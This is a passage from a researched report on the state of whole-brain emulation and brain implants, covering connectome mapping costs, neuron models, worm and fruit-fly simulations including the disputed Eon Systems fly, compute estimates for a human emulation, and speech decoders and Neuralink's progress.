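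Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 262,144 combinations, so many of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would have to share a barcode. Sharing does little harm if the neurons are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a case with 25 proteins, which allow about 34 million combinations. Roughly 10 million neurons in a human brain, or about 0.01%, would then have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to, and their positions would help to tell many of them apart.

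Getting the barcodes into the neurons is a bigger problem. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The barcode proteins must also spread evenly to the far ends of each axon, or the same neuron will seem to have different barcodes in different places. Because only living cells can make the proteins, a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan.

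A rival method maps connections without tracing neurons. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois tagged neurons with RNA barcodes, which special proteins carried to the synapses. The researchers then isolated the synapses and sequenced the pair of barcodes in each one to learn which two neurons it had joined. They have mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons this way and hope to map a whole mouse brain. The method is fast, but it produces a list of connections without the shapes of the neurons, and an emulation may need both.

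### What a mouse brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published the best-known estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary for Asimov Press, twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the manual proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

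Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. PATHFINDER alone could not lower the cost that far. Even if it made proofreading 84 times faster, Wellcome's proofreading cost would fall only to between $83 million and $250 million. The electron microscopes would still cost $200 million to $300 million, for a total of at least $280 million.

To reach $100 million, the project would also have to switch to expansion microscopy. At LICONN's speed, about 77 light microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. They would cost roughly $19 million at $250,000 each, although barcodes need several rounds of staining and imaging, which would raise the number. The lower price therefore depends on three assumptions:

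- **Expansion works on a whole brain.** The LICONN sample was about one 500,000th of a mouse brain, and the PRISM sample about one 50,000th.
- **Barcodes reach nearly every neuron.** Current viruses fall far short of this.
- **Automatic tracing works as well on expanded tissue as on electron-microscope images.** LICONN gives some support here, because its developers used Google's older tracing software and matched the accuracy of good electron-microscope maps, but people still proofread the result.

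Each of these is plausible, but nobody has yet combined the methods on even a cubic millimetre. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a less optimistic price in one place, where it budgets $1 billion for a whole mouse connectome. Wellcome's figure better reflects what a funder would have paid in 2023, and Schons's better reflects what one might pay if all three methods succeed.

### From a mouse to a human

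Zanichelli and colleagues give the numbers needed to work out how long electron microscopes would take:

- A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 mm³. At 10 nanometres a side, that is 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels.
- A multi-beam microscope that never stopped could record 200 million voxels a second, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a year. One mouse brain would therefore take about 80 microscope-years, for example 20 microscopes running for four years.
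- A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

A 2026 estimate that arrives at this total describes the mouse scan as if it had already happened, but the 80 microscope-years are a calculation, and probably an optimistic one. Wellcome's figure of 20 microscopes for five years comes to 100 microscope-years. Elsewhere, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years, which would bring the human total to about half a million. Collins and colleagues start from the speed of microscopes that researchers have built. The one that imaged the human sample would need 438 years for a mouse brain and over a million for a human one. A newer design, at $500,000 per microscope, might need 140 years for a mouse brain and 333,000 for a human one.

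The same 2026 estimate puts a human scan by electron microscope at about $100 billion. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging costs by 2,400 gives $480 billion to $720 billion. Mass production would presumably lower the cost, but $100 billion looks optimistic.

LICONN, which uses light microscopes, would take about 900,000 microscope-years to image a human brain at its current 1.3 mm³ a year, far longer than electron microscopes would. However, a light microscope called ExA-SPIM already records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many as LICONN's. If it could keep up that rate on tissue prepared for LICONN, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. Dalrymple's 2023 plan, which would also have identified dozens of proteins, would have taken about 6 million microscope-years.

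ExA-SPIM cannot yet do this because its images are too coarse. It resolves about 250 nanometres in tissue expanded four times. Expanding the tissue 16 times would improve that to about 60 nanometres, compared with 20 for LICONN. A new lens for the system should reach 50 to 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse to trace every neuron. Engineers would have to make the optics about three times sharper without slowing them down, or expand the tissue much further. The figure of 16,000 is best read as a goal for engineers.

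The 2026 estimate gives three prices for this faster scan. The highest, about $4 billion, is for buying enough microscopes to finish in one year. That would take 16,000 ExA-SPIMs, which would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion in total at the $175,000 to $250,000 each that Zanichelli and colleagues report. The second price, $1 billion to $2 billion, covers only the parts. The lowest, about $1 billion, assumes that the work is spread over several years and so needs fewer microscopes. All three leave out most of the labour, storage and proofreading needed to produce a connectome. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses a budget of $100 billion for a complete human map.

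Preparing the tissue would be a large industrial job. If technicians could process the brain in blocks of one cubic millimetre, they would have 1.2 million to prepare. Each block would need several days of soaking and swelling and about an hour and a half of hands-on work, and the hands-on work would total about 900 person-years. But high-expansion methods typically use sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so each block would have to be cut into 15 or 20 pieces. Extra rounds of staining to identify more proteins would add to the work.

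Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, when all the world's digital storage in 2025 came to about 16. (A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.) The Allen Institute, which helped to map the mouse sample, considers electron microscopy of an entire human brain impossible for this reason. A recent compression method makes that less certain, because it shrinks electron-microscope images up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing. At that rate, the images would fill about 20 exabytes, which would cost roughly $200 million to store at the disk prices Collins and colleagues quote.

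Proofreading would be a far bigger problem. At 3.5 hours for each of 86 billion neurons, people would need 300 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years. PATHFINDER's best-case improvement would still leave 1.8 million person-years, so software would have to do nearly all the checking. Proofreading is also the part of the job most likely to benefit from progress in AI, since better software would not shorten the days that tissue takes to swell.

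Some projects aim for a coarser map. The Allen Institute wants to trace the large, insulated axons that run between distant parts of the human brain. A group of about ten synchrotrons in Asia and Australia plans to X-ray a whole human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. These maps would show where cells lie and which regions they connect, but not the synapses.

### What a map leaves out

A connectome made with electron microscopes records the shape of neurons but very little of their chemistry. It does not directly show receptors or the ion channels that determine how readily a neuron fires. Software can recover some of the missing chemistry from the images, and Berg and colleagues used it to predict which chemical each fly neuron releases. Expansion microscopy can add about 20 proteins to the map, but Zanichelli and colleagues count hundreds of chemical signals that modulate brain activity.

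Electron-microscope maps also tend to miss gap junctions, direct connections only about 2 nanometres wide that carry electric current between cells. LICONN has shown gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glial cell, by staining for the protein that forms them.

A map also records the brain at only one moment. Synapses can change within minutes, and neurons grow and lose branches over days or weeks. Researchers cannot watch these changes across a whole brain at this resolution, because they can slice each brain only once. They also cannot tell from a single brain which connections the whole species shares and which came from one animal's experience. They can now compare maps of several flies, but a second or third mouse map would cost about as much as the first.

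## From a wiring map to a working mind

Researchers published the wiring map, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and nobody has emulated the animal yet. A connectome leaves out how strongly one neuron affects another, how long the effect lasts and how the connection changes with use.

Even the worm's wiring doesn't reliably predict how its signals travel. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They reported that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. To turn a map into a working model, researchers have to add rules for how each neuron responds to input, how each synapse passes signals on, and how both change over time.

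### Models of a neuron

The simplest common model of a spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, treats the cell as a single point with one changing quantity, the voltage across its membrane:

τ du/dt = −(u − E) + R I(t)

- u is the voltage at time t, and du/dt is how fast it is changing.
- E is the resting voltage, to which u returns when there is no input.
- I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far a given current can move the voltage.
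- τ (tau) is the time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the voltage changes.

When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and u drops back to a reset value. Suppose the resting and reset voltages are both −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and τ is 20 milliseconds. The voltage must then rise by 15 millivolts for the neuron to fire. A steady current that would eventually raise it by 20 brings it to the threshold in about 28 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. A current that would raise it by 30 makes the neuron fire about 72 times a second. One that would raise it by only 14 never makes it fire, because the charge leaks away too fast.

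This model leaves out the mechanism that produces a spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described it in 1952, after experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. Their model has separate currents for sodium, potassium and a general leak. The sodium current, for example, is g m³h (V − E), where g is the membrane's maximum sodium conductance, V is the voltage and E is now the voltage at which sodium stops flowing. The numbers m and h, each between 0 and 1, describe how far two kinds of gate in the sodium channels have opened. The spike rises and falls because these gates respond to voltage at different speeds.

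Modellers can also divide a neuron into connected compartments, each with its own voltage, so that its input branches can process signals separately. The table gives the approximate computing power required for each option.

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per neuron per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Voltage at one point | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable, which together can produce bursts of spikes | 10–40 if run coarsely, up to thousands if run precisely |
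| Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and the state of the ion-channel gates | A few hundred to over 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley with five compartments | The same in five connected parts of the cell | About 3,450 |

At the most detailed end of the scale, molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms. Even on powerful computers, these simulations cover a few microseconds at most, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to use molecular dynamics only to improve simpler models.

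An emulation also needs models of synapses. The crudest model gives each synapse a fixed strength. A better one, the Tsodyks-Markram model, gives each synapse a store of resources that every spike partly depletes and that refills over time, so the tenth spike in a rapid burst may have less effect than the first.

A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. Each added parameter needs a value, and models with different combinations of values can reproduce the same recording but behave differently in other conditions. Scans can supply some of these values. In 2021, researchers measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength.

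### From milliseconds to weeks

A brain changes at many speeds. A spike takes about a millisecond. Recent activity makes synapses stronger or weaker for a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes and hours, and the wiring itself changes over days and weeks.

Researchers have spent decades testing the equations for the fastest processes, but they know much less about the slow ones. Under one well-known learning rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. Simple versions of the rule wrongly predict the effects of bursts and firing frequency. More elaborate versions fit laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. Lasting changes to synapses also depend on enzymes,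 gene activity and new proteins, none of which appear in the usual rules.

Destructive scanning cannot reveal the rules for how synapses change, because it captures each synapse only once. To work out those rules, researchers would need to know a synapse's state before and after a change, and the signals it received in between.

Most brain models therefore keep their synapses fixed, except for changes that last only seconds. A human emulation of this kind could not form new memories, a limit Dalrymple also expected of his uploads.

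Researchers could look for the rules in neurons grown from stem cells. They would stimulate a neuron in a known way, preserve it at a chosen moment and measure its molecules. A 2026 estimate puts the cost at roughly $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million. The estimate doesn't specify how many measurements would be needed to find the rules, and neurons in a dish may not behave as they would in a brain. Simulating the chemistry instead is currently far more expensive. For a 2025 simulation, one supercomputer node needed about ten days to cover ten seconds of a single chemical pathway in one of the tiny bumps where a neuron receives signals.

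The rules may be much the same in everyone, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in how their synapses learn. If so, researchers would have to do most of this work only once.

### Attempts on the worm

The worm should be the easiest animal to emulate, and people have been trying since the 1990s. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the connectome with a simulated body. It lacked electrical recordings for most of the worm's ion channels, so its members borrowed values from other species. The simulated worm's neurons could signal its muscles to make it crawl, but nothing its body sensed affected the neurons.

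BAAIWorm, published in 2024, closed that loop. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The team checked single-neuron models against electrical recordings from five real neurons, then adjusted the connections until activity across the network resembled recordings from living worms. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag, and it stops moving forward properly if the researchers remove its synapses.

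BAAIWorm is a real advance on OpenWorm, but it models less than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour. The team tuned the model's connections to match recorded neural activity, so that match is weaker evidence than it looks. The connections then stay fixed, so the model can't learn which smells mean food, as real worms do.

Other researchers have tried working without any biological detail. In 2024 a team trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The error fell steadily as the team added data. From that trend, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predictions nine times as long would need recordings from about 8,400 worms, though such a network would still be only a simulation.

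### The 2024 model of the fly brain

Fruit flies have provided a stronger test. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) applied the integrate-and-fire equation to all of the roughly 127,400 neurons in a female fly's connectome. The number of synapses between two neurons determined how strongly one affected the other. Whether a neuron excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to depended on which chemical it releases, which software had already predicted.

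The team chose only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse on the next neuron's voltage, and took the other values from earlier studies. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (feeding tube), would fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

The result depended on the connectome's specific connection strengths. Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after the team shuffled the strengths at random.

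In the broadest test, the team took 106 types of neuron from the region that controls feeding, activated each type in the model, and noted whether MN9 fired. They also bred flies in which light switched on the same neurons, and watched whether the proboscis extended.

| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

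The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. However, few neurons trigger feeding, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model's performance on the 14 types that do trigger feeding is more informative. It found 10 of them, with one false alarm, which is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But the result depends on how strongly the team activates the neurons, and raising the rate from 50 to 200 spikes a second added five false alarms.

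Zanichelli and colleagues give an overall accuracy of 91 per cent for 164 predictions about the feeding and grooming circuits. Neither percentage measures how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one. Futurism wrongly reported that the 2024 model, which had no body, predicted "the motor behavior of the simulated fly" with 95 per cent accuracy.

Some of the model's mistakes have likely explanations. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by silencing a neuron that normally suppresses feeding. In the model, every neuron stays silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also failed to predict that a type called Usnea is important for feeding. Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene in these neurons that is needed to make neuropeptides (small signalling proteins), and feeding suffered just as it did when they silenced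 the neurons. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. In the company's video, a fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the result, but the figure appears to come from tests of the earlier model without a body. Andregg attributed the success to only four things: the wiring, connection strengths based on synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the integrate-and-fire equation.

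The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days later and was much more careful. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Two types steer the fly, one sets its forward speed, and MN9 starts feeding.
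4. Body software converts these commands into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The connectome therefore accounts for how a taste or a touch leads to a command, but not for how the fly walks. Software that had already learned to imitate real flies moves the legs of the body, a published model called NeuroMechFly with 87 joints. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect the body. They read only a few of these neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000. They also connected a model of the fly's visual system, but they call its signals "decorative" because these hardly affect what the fly does.

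The simulated fly cannot learn, because experience does not change its synapses. It also has no hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way however much it has eaten.

Neuroscientists objected strongly to the word "uploaded". According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, some accused Eon of misleading conduct. Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence (quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*).

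The most serious scientific criticism is that almost any network might have produced the walking. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the point by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how this hybrid learned to walk like a fly, although worms have no legs. A reviewer of the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, explains that the team left the worm network unchanged and trained only the added software that translated between the worm's neurons and the fly's body.

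Eon's engineers set the translation by hand, unlike the sphinx's, but trained software coordinates the legs in both. The objection is weaker for the feeding, because Shiu and colleagues had shown that shuffled connections almost never activate MN9. Eon could answer its critics by putting a shuffled brain into the same body and reporting which behaviours disappear. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that, without published details, nobody can tell whether the fly is more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

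The same comparison matters for any work that trains a connectome. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, turned the whole fly connectome into a controller and trained it by trial and error to move a simulated fly. The controller performed stably on several kinds of movement. Good performance after training is weak evidence that the wiring helped unless differently wired networks, trained in the same way, do worse.

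Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the dispute by calling for agreed standards of success. Among existing tests, ZAPBench gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. Another proposed test is whether a virtual animal behaves indistinguishably from a real one in unfamiliar surroundings. Neither would be enough alone, because a model can predict activity or imitate behaviour without working like the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose also switching particular neurons on or off in both the animal and the model and comparing the results.

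### Computing a human brain

Models of larger brains are much sketchier. The Allen Institute reports that scientists have modelled certain regions of the mouse brain, including a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. The largest simulation at human scale is the 2024 test on 14,000 graphics processors, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of real speed. At that rate, simulating a day of brain activity would have taken about four months. The test's purpose was to find out whether computers could handle that many neurons.

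A more realistic model would need much more computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a human brain made of five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, which the computer updates every 0.1 milliseconds:

- Each of the 86 billion neurons needs about 3.45 million operations a second, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁷.
- Each of the 170 trillion synapses needs about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second, for a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹.
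- Together they need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it.

An H100, a processor that many AI data centres use, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind a brain model needs, so the calculations alone would take roughly 209,000 of them. Memory traffic could take millions, because the processors would have to fetch the data for every synapse 10,000 times a second. At 16 bytes per synapse, that is 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) every second.

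Most of that work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second and in nearly every update nothing has happened at a given synapse. Event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike. If neurons fire once a second on average, the total for all synapses falls by a factor of 800, to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

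The neurons still need continuous updating, so the overall total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷. In the 2026 estimate, the expected reduction in practice is 10- to 50-fold, because tracking spikes and sending them between processors takes extra work.

Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to store a synapse's state even when the synapse is silent and needs no calculation. Storing the synapses, including the variables that long-term learning would need, takes 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain would take 37,500 to 62,500 of them.

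The 2026 estimate's lower range of 10,000 to 40,000 assumes compression, mainly by deleting the weakest synapses, perhaps half of them or even nine-tenths. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works properly after such deletion, and in a copy of a particular person, the deleted synapses might hold some of that person's memories.

Newer hardware helps more reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a processor with 288 gigabytes of memory, and about 10,400 to 17,400 of these could hold the uncompressed brain. El Capitan, a supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In theory, it could already hold and run one such brain, though moving the data would probably slow it down. Moving data has become the harder problem for engineers in general, because processing power has roughly tripled every two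 years, while the speed of memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4.

### Why a fast copy is hard to build

A computer that updates the emulated brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 100 microseconds to complete each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. In that time, every processor has to finish its calculations and exchange spikes with the others.

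If 20,000 processors share the work, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs around 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, this leaves 9 microseconds for communication. At ten times, the calculations alone take too long. Adding processors would shorten the calculations but raise the cost. At 100 times human speed, each update would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel from one processor to another and back.

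Engineers might raise this ceiling somewhat. A signal takes roughly half a millisecond or more to cross a chemical synapse, so processors may not have to exchange spikes after every update. Simpler neuron models would also require fewer calculations. But with hardware like today's, an emulation would run at close to human speed, far slower than Bostrom's comparison between electronic components and neurons suggests. To get more thinking done, its owners would mostly have to run more copies.

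### Mandelbaum's objection

These calculations assume that five compartments and a simple synapse capture everything important. If they do not, emulation could require vastly more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the important details may be so small that emulation would lose its main attraction, which is that people could copy a brain without first understanding it.

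Mandelbaum (2022) notes in *Everything and More* that neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine affect every neuron and synapse in *C. elegans*. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. A drug can send someone to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing their connectome. A wiring map therefore cannot capture a person's state of mind, and may also miss lasting traits such as calmness or energy.

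Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. Functionalists such as Chalmers can accept that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons, a view Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalism. Emulation would then need far more data, and if it had to copy every molecule, it would be unworkable for a very long time. The other response is to hold that only biological systems can be conscious, which would rule out consciousness in any computer model.

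The philosopher Ned Block defends this biological theory with an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can name three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then asks for. When asked to name as many letters as they can from the whole display, they still name only three or four. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve, and that consciousness therefore cannot simply mean that information is available for thought and speech. Others interpret the result differently, and Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory remains a live possibility.

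He thinks the question matters even to people who only want the copies to be clever. A copy will work on a problem only if it wants to solve it. If wanting requires feeling, an unconscious copy might have no motives, and its makers would have a powerful computer that they did not know how to direct.

The usual reply is that a model can leave out much detail and still work. It could include a neuromodulator's concentration and its effect on each type of neuron without tracking individual molecules. In the worm, researchers have already identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor it activates. Modeling them all would be a lot of work, but far less than modeling every molecule. Careful supporters of emulation don't rely on wiring alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues include interacting neuromodulators in their minimum standard. Mandelbaum's argument is strongest against claims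 that anatomy is enough, but he concludes too quickly that a model must go beyond neurons to individual molecules.

The fly model supports the reply to some extent. It leaves out almost all of the brain's chemistry and still identified most of the neurons that trigger feeding, and Andregg takes its success as a sign of how much information the wiring contains. But extending a proboscis is a quick reflex, and Usnea, one of the neurons the model got wrong, seems to depend on the kind of chemistry Mandelbaum has in mind. Moods, appetites and learning probably depend on that chemistry more than a reflex does.

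His argument about motives is less convincing, since a copy that reproduced the original's behaviour would pursue the same goals whether or not it felt anything. But the argument applies to a copy that leaves out the effects of hunger and dopamine, as the worm and fly models do. The worm would be the easiest animal to use to find out how much chemistry a model needs. Researchers could add neuropeptides and learning rules to a simulated worm a few at a time and see when it began to learn which smells mean food, as real worms do.

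## What brain implants can do and what limits them

Building a brain-computer interface takes much less knowledge of the brain than building an emulation, because the interface's software only has to find patterns in neurons' signals that correspond to what the person is trying to do, not reproduce how the neurons work. Researchers began with single electrodes in monkeys' brains in the 1960s, and by 2006 a consortium called BrainGate had enabled people with paralysis to move a computer cursor, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Implants can now turn attempted speech into text at nearly half the speed of ordinary conversation.

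### From spikes to words

The most thoroughly documented speech implant belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe nearly two years of his life with it. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Few people can understand him when he talks, but the neurons there still fire when he tries. The system turns their activity into words in four steps:

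1. A computer samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. It counts a spike whenever the voltage dips past a threshold of 4.5 times the electrode's typical signal level, and it also measures the overall power of the fast signals.
2. Every 20 milliseconds it combines these two measurements from all the electrodes into a list of 512 numbers.
3. A neural network reads the lists and, every 80 milliseconds, gives a probability for each of the 39 speech sounds of American English, and for silence.
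4. Language models find the likeliest sequence of words, drawing on a vocabulary of 125,000. When the man finishes a sentence, a large language model compares several candidates, and the final version appears about two seconds later.

To train the network, the researchers showed the man sentences and asked him to try to say them, so they knew which sounds he intended. The training method infers when each sound occurred. The software keeps retraining in the background because the signals drift from day to day.

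The language models correct many mistakes. If the network's output is ambiguous between "b" and "p", the rest of the sentence usually shows which is right. But the models can also turn a poor signal into fluent nonsense. For example, one decoded sentence was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which the man marked as only mostly correct.

He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 using a mouse controlled by head movements. He also kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest version of the system got 99.2 per cent of words right. It had more trouble with everyday conversation, where it decoded 53 per cent of his sentences perfectly, he corrected another 13 per cent, and he rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. The equipment is cumbersome. Cables plug into sockets on his skull,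 and his carers spend about 20 minutes each day setting up a cart full of computers.

### Why writing to the brain is harder

Implants can read a movement from a small sample of neurons because many cells carry overlapping information about it. Stimulation has to create the right activity in the brain, and no language model can correct the result afterwards. Current from an electrode excites whatever cells and passing fibres are near it, while a natural thought involves particular cells scattered among others that stay inactive. A stronger current reaches more neurons but is even less selective, and too much can cause a seizure or damage tissue.

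To write information into the brain, engineers also have to know which signals to send. A patient can help train a decoder by trying to say a known sentence, but nobody knows which pattern of spikes would mean "the capital of Mongolia" to a particular person. The successful devices mostly send simple signals to places whose layout scientists understand. A cochlear implant can restore useful hearing with about twenty electrodes because the inner ear arranges its nerve fibres by pitch. In a 2021 trial, Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever his robotic hand gripped something. The sensation cut the median time he needed to pick up and move objects from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

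Sight is harder for brain implants to provide. Neuralink plans to stimulate the brain's visual pathways with a second device, Blindsight. Musk said in October 2026 that the device was ready from an engineering standpoint and awaiting regulatory approval, according to NDTV Profit.

Skills would be harder still. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting errors, all of which developed together through practice. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether engineers could write facts or abstract concepts directly.

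The nearest thing to writing information into the brain is the memory prosthesis, which researchers have tested on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded neurons in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, while patients memorised images. A model learned the firing patterns that accompanied correct answers, and the electrodes then delivered those patterns during new trials. Performance rose by 35 to 37 per cent over each patient's baseline.

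*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat et al., 2018) describes a simpler method, used with 25 patients. The system sent a pulse only when the recordings suggested that the patient was about to fail to learn a word. Recall improved by about 15 per cent, so someone who would have remembered ten words might remember eleven or twelve.

These are useful gains for people with poor memories, but the stimulation has to be in the right place at the right time. In a 2016 study of 49 patients, Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region without regard to what the brain was doing, and memory got worse. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the successful trials may also have corrected a deficit that healthy people don't have. Both trials measured memory for recently seen words or images, which is far less than the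 added memory that supporters of merging hope for.

### Neuralink and its rivals in 2026

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today, four times as many electrodes as Card's participant has. It is wireless and sits entirely under the skin. More than 30 people had received one by 25 November 2026, when the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration would let it begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). The trial will enrol people with ALS and test whether controlling devices by thought makes them more independent in daily life, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*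 (2026).

Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* (2024) reported that some threads of Neuralink's implant pulled out of the first patient's brain within weeks, which left fewer working electrodes and slowed his cursor. Neuralink then made changes, and the company reported in January 2026 that 18 of the next 20 participants had a better signal, as summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The company reported no serious harm from the device.

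Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The usual test is a grid of N tiles in which the user has to click on whichever one lights up:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

Card's participant used a grid of 196 tiles, so each correct click conveyed about 7.6 bits. His score of 2.9 bits a second equals one correct click every 2.6 seconds, after subtracting mistakes. According to Neuralink, able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10 bits a second. Several of its participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week.

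An ordinary eye tracker can still compete with an implant. On a grid with larger tiles, Card's participant scored 2.59 bits a second with the eye tracker and 1.67 with the implant, but the implant was much better on small tiles.

Neuralink's best speech result came in October 2026. *«Телепатия»* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and an error rate of 5.8 per cent. An implant tested in 2023 reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of the same size, but nearly a quarter of the words were wrong. Card's participant was slower than Neuralink's but more accurate, averaging about 50 words a minute with 3.5 per cent errors when he silently mouthed prompted sentences.

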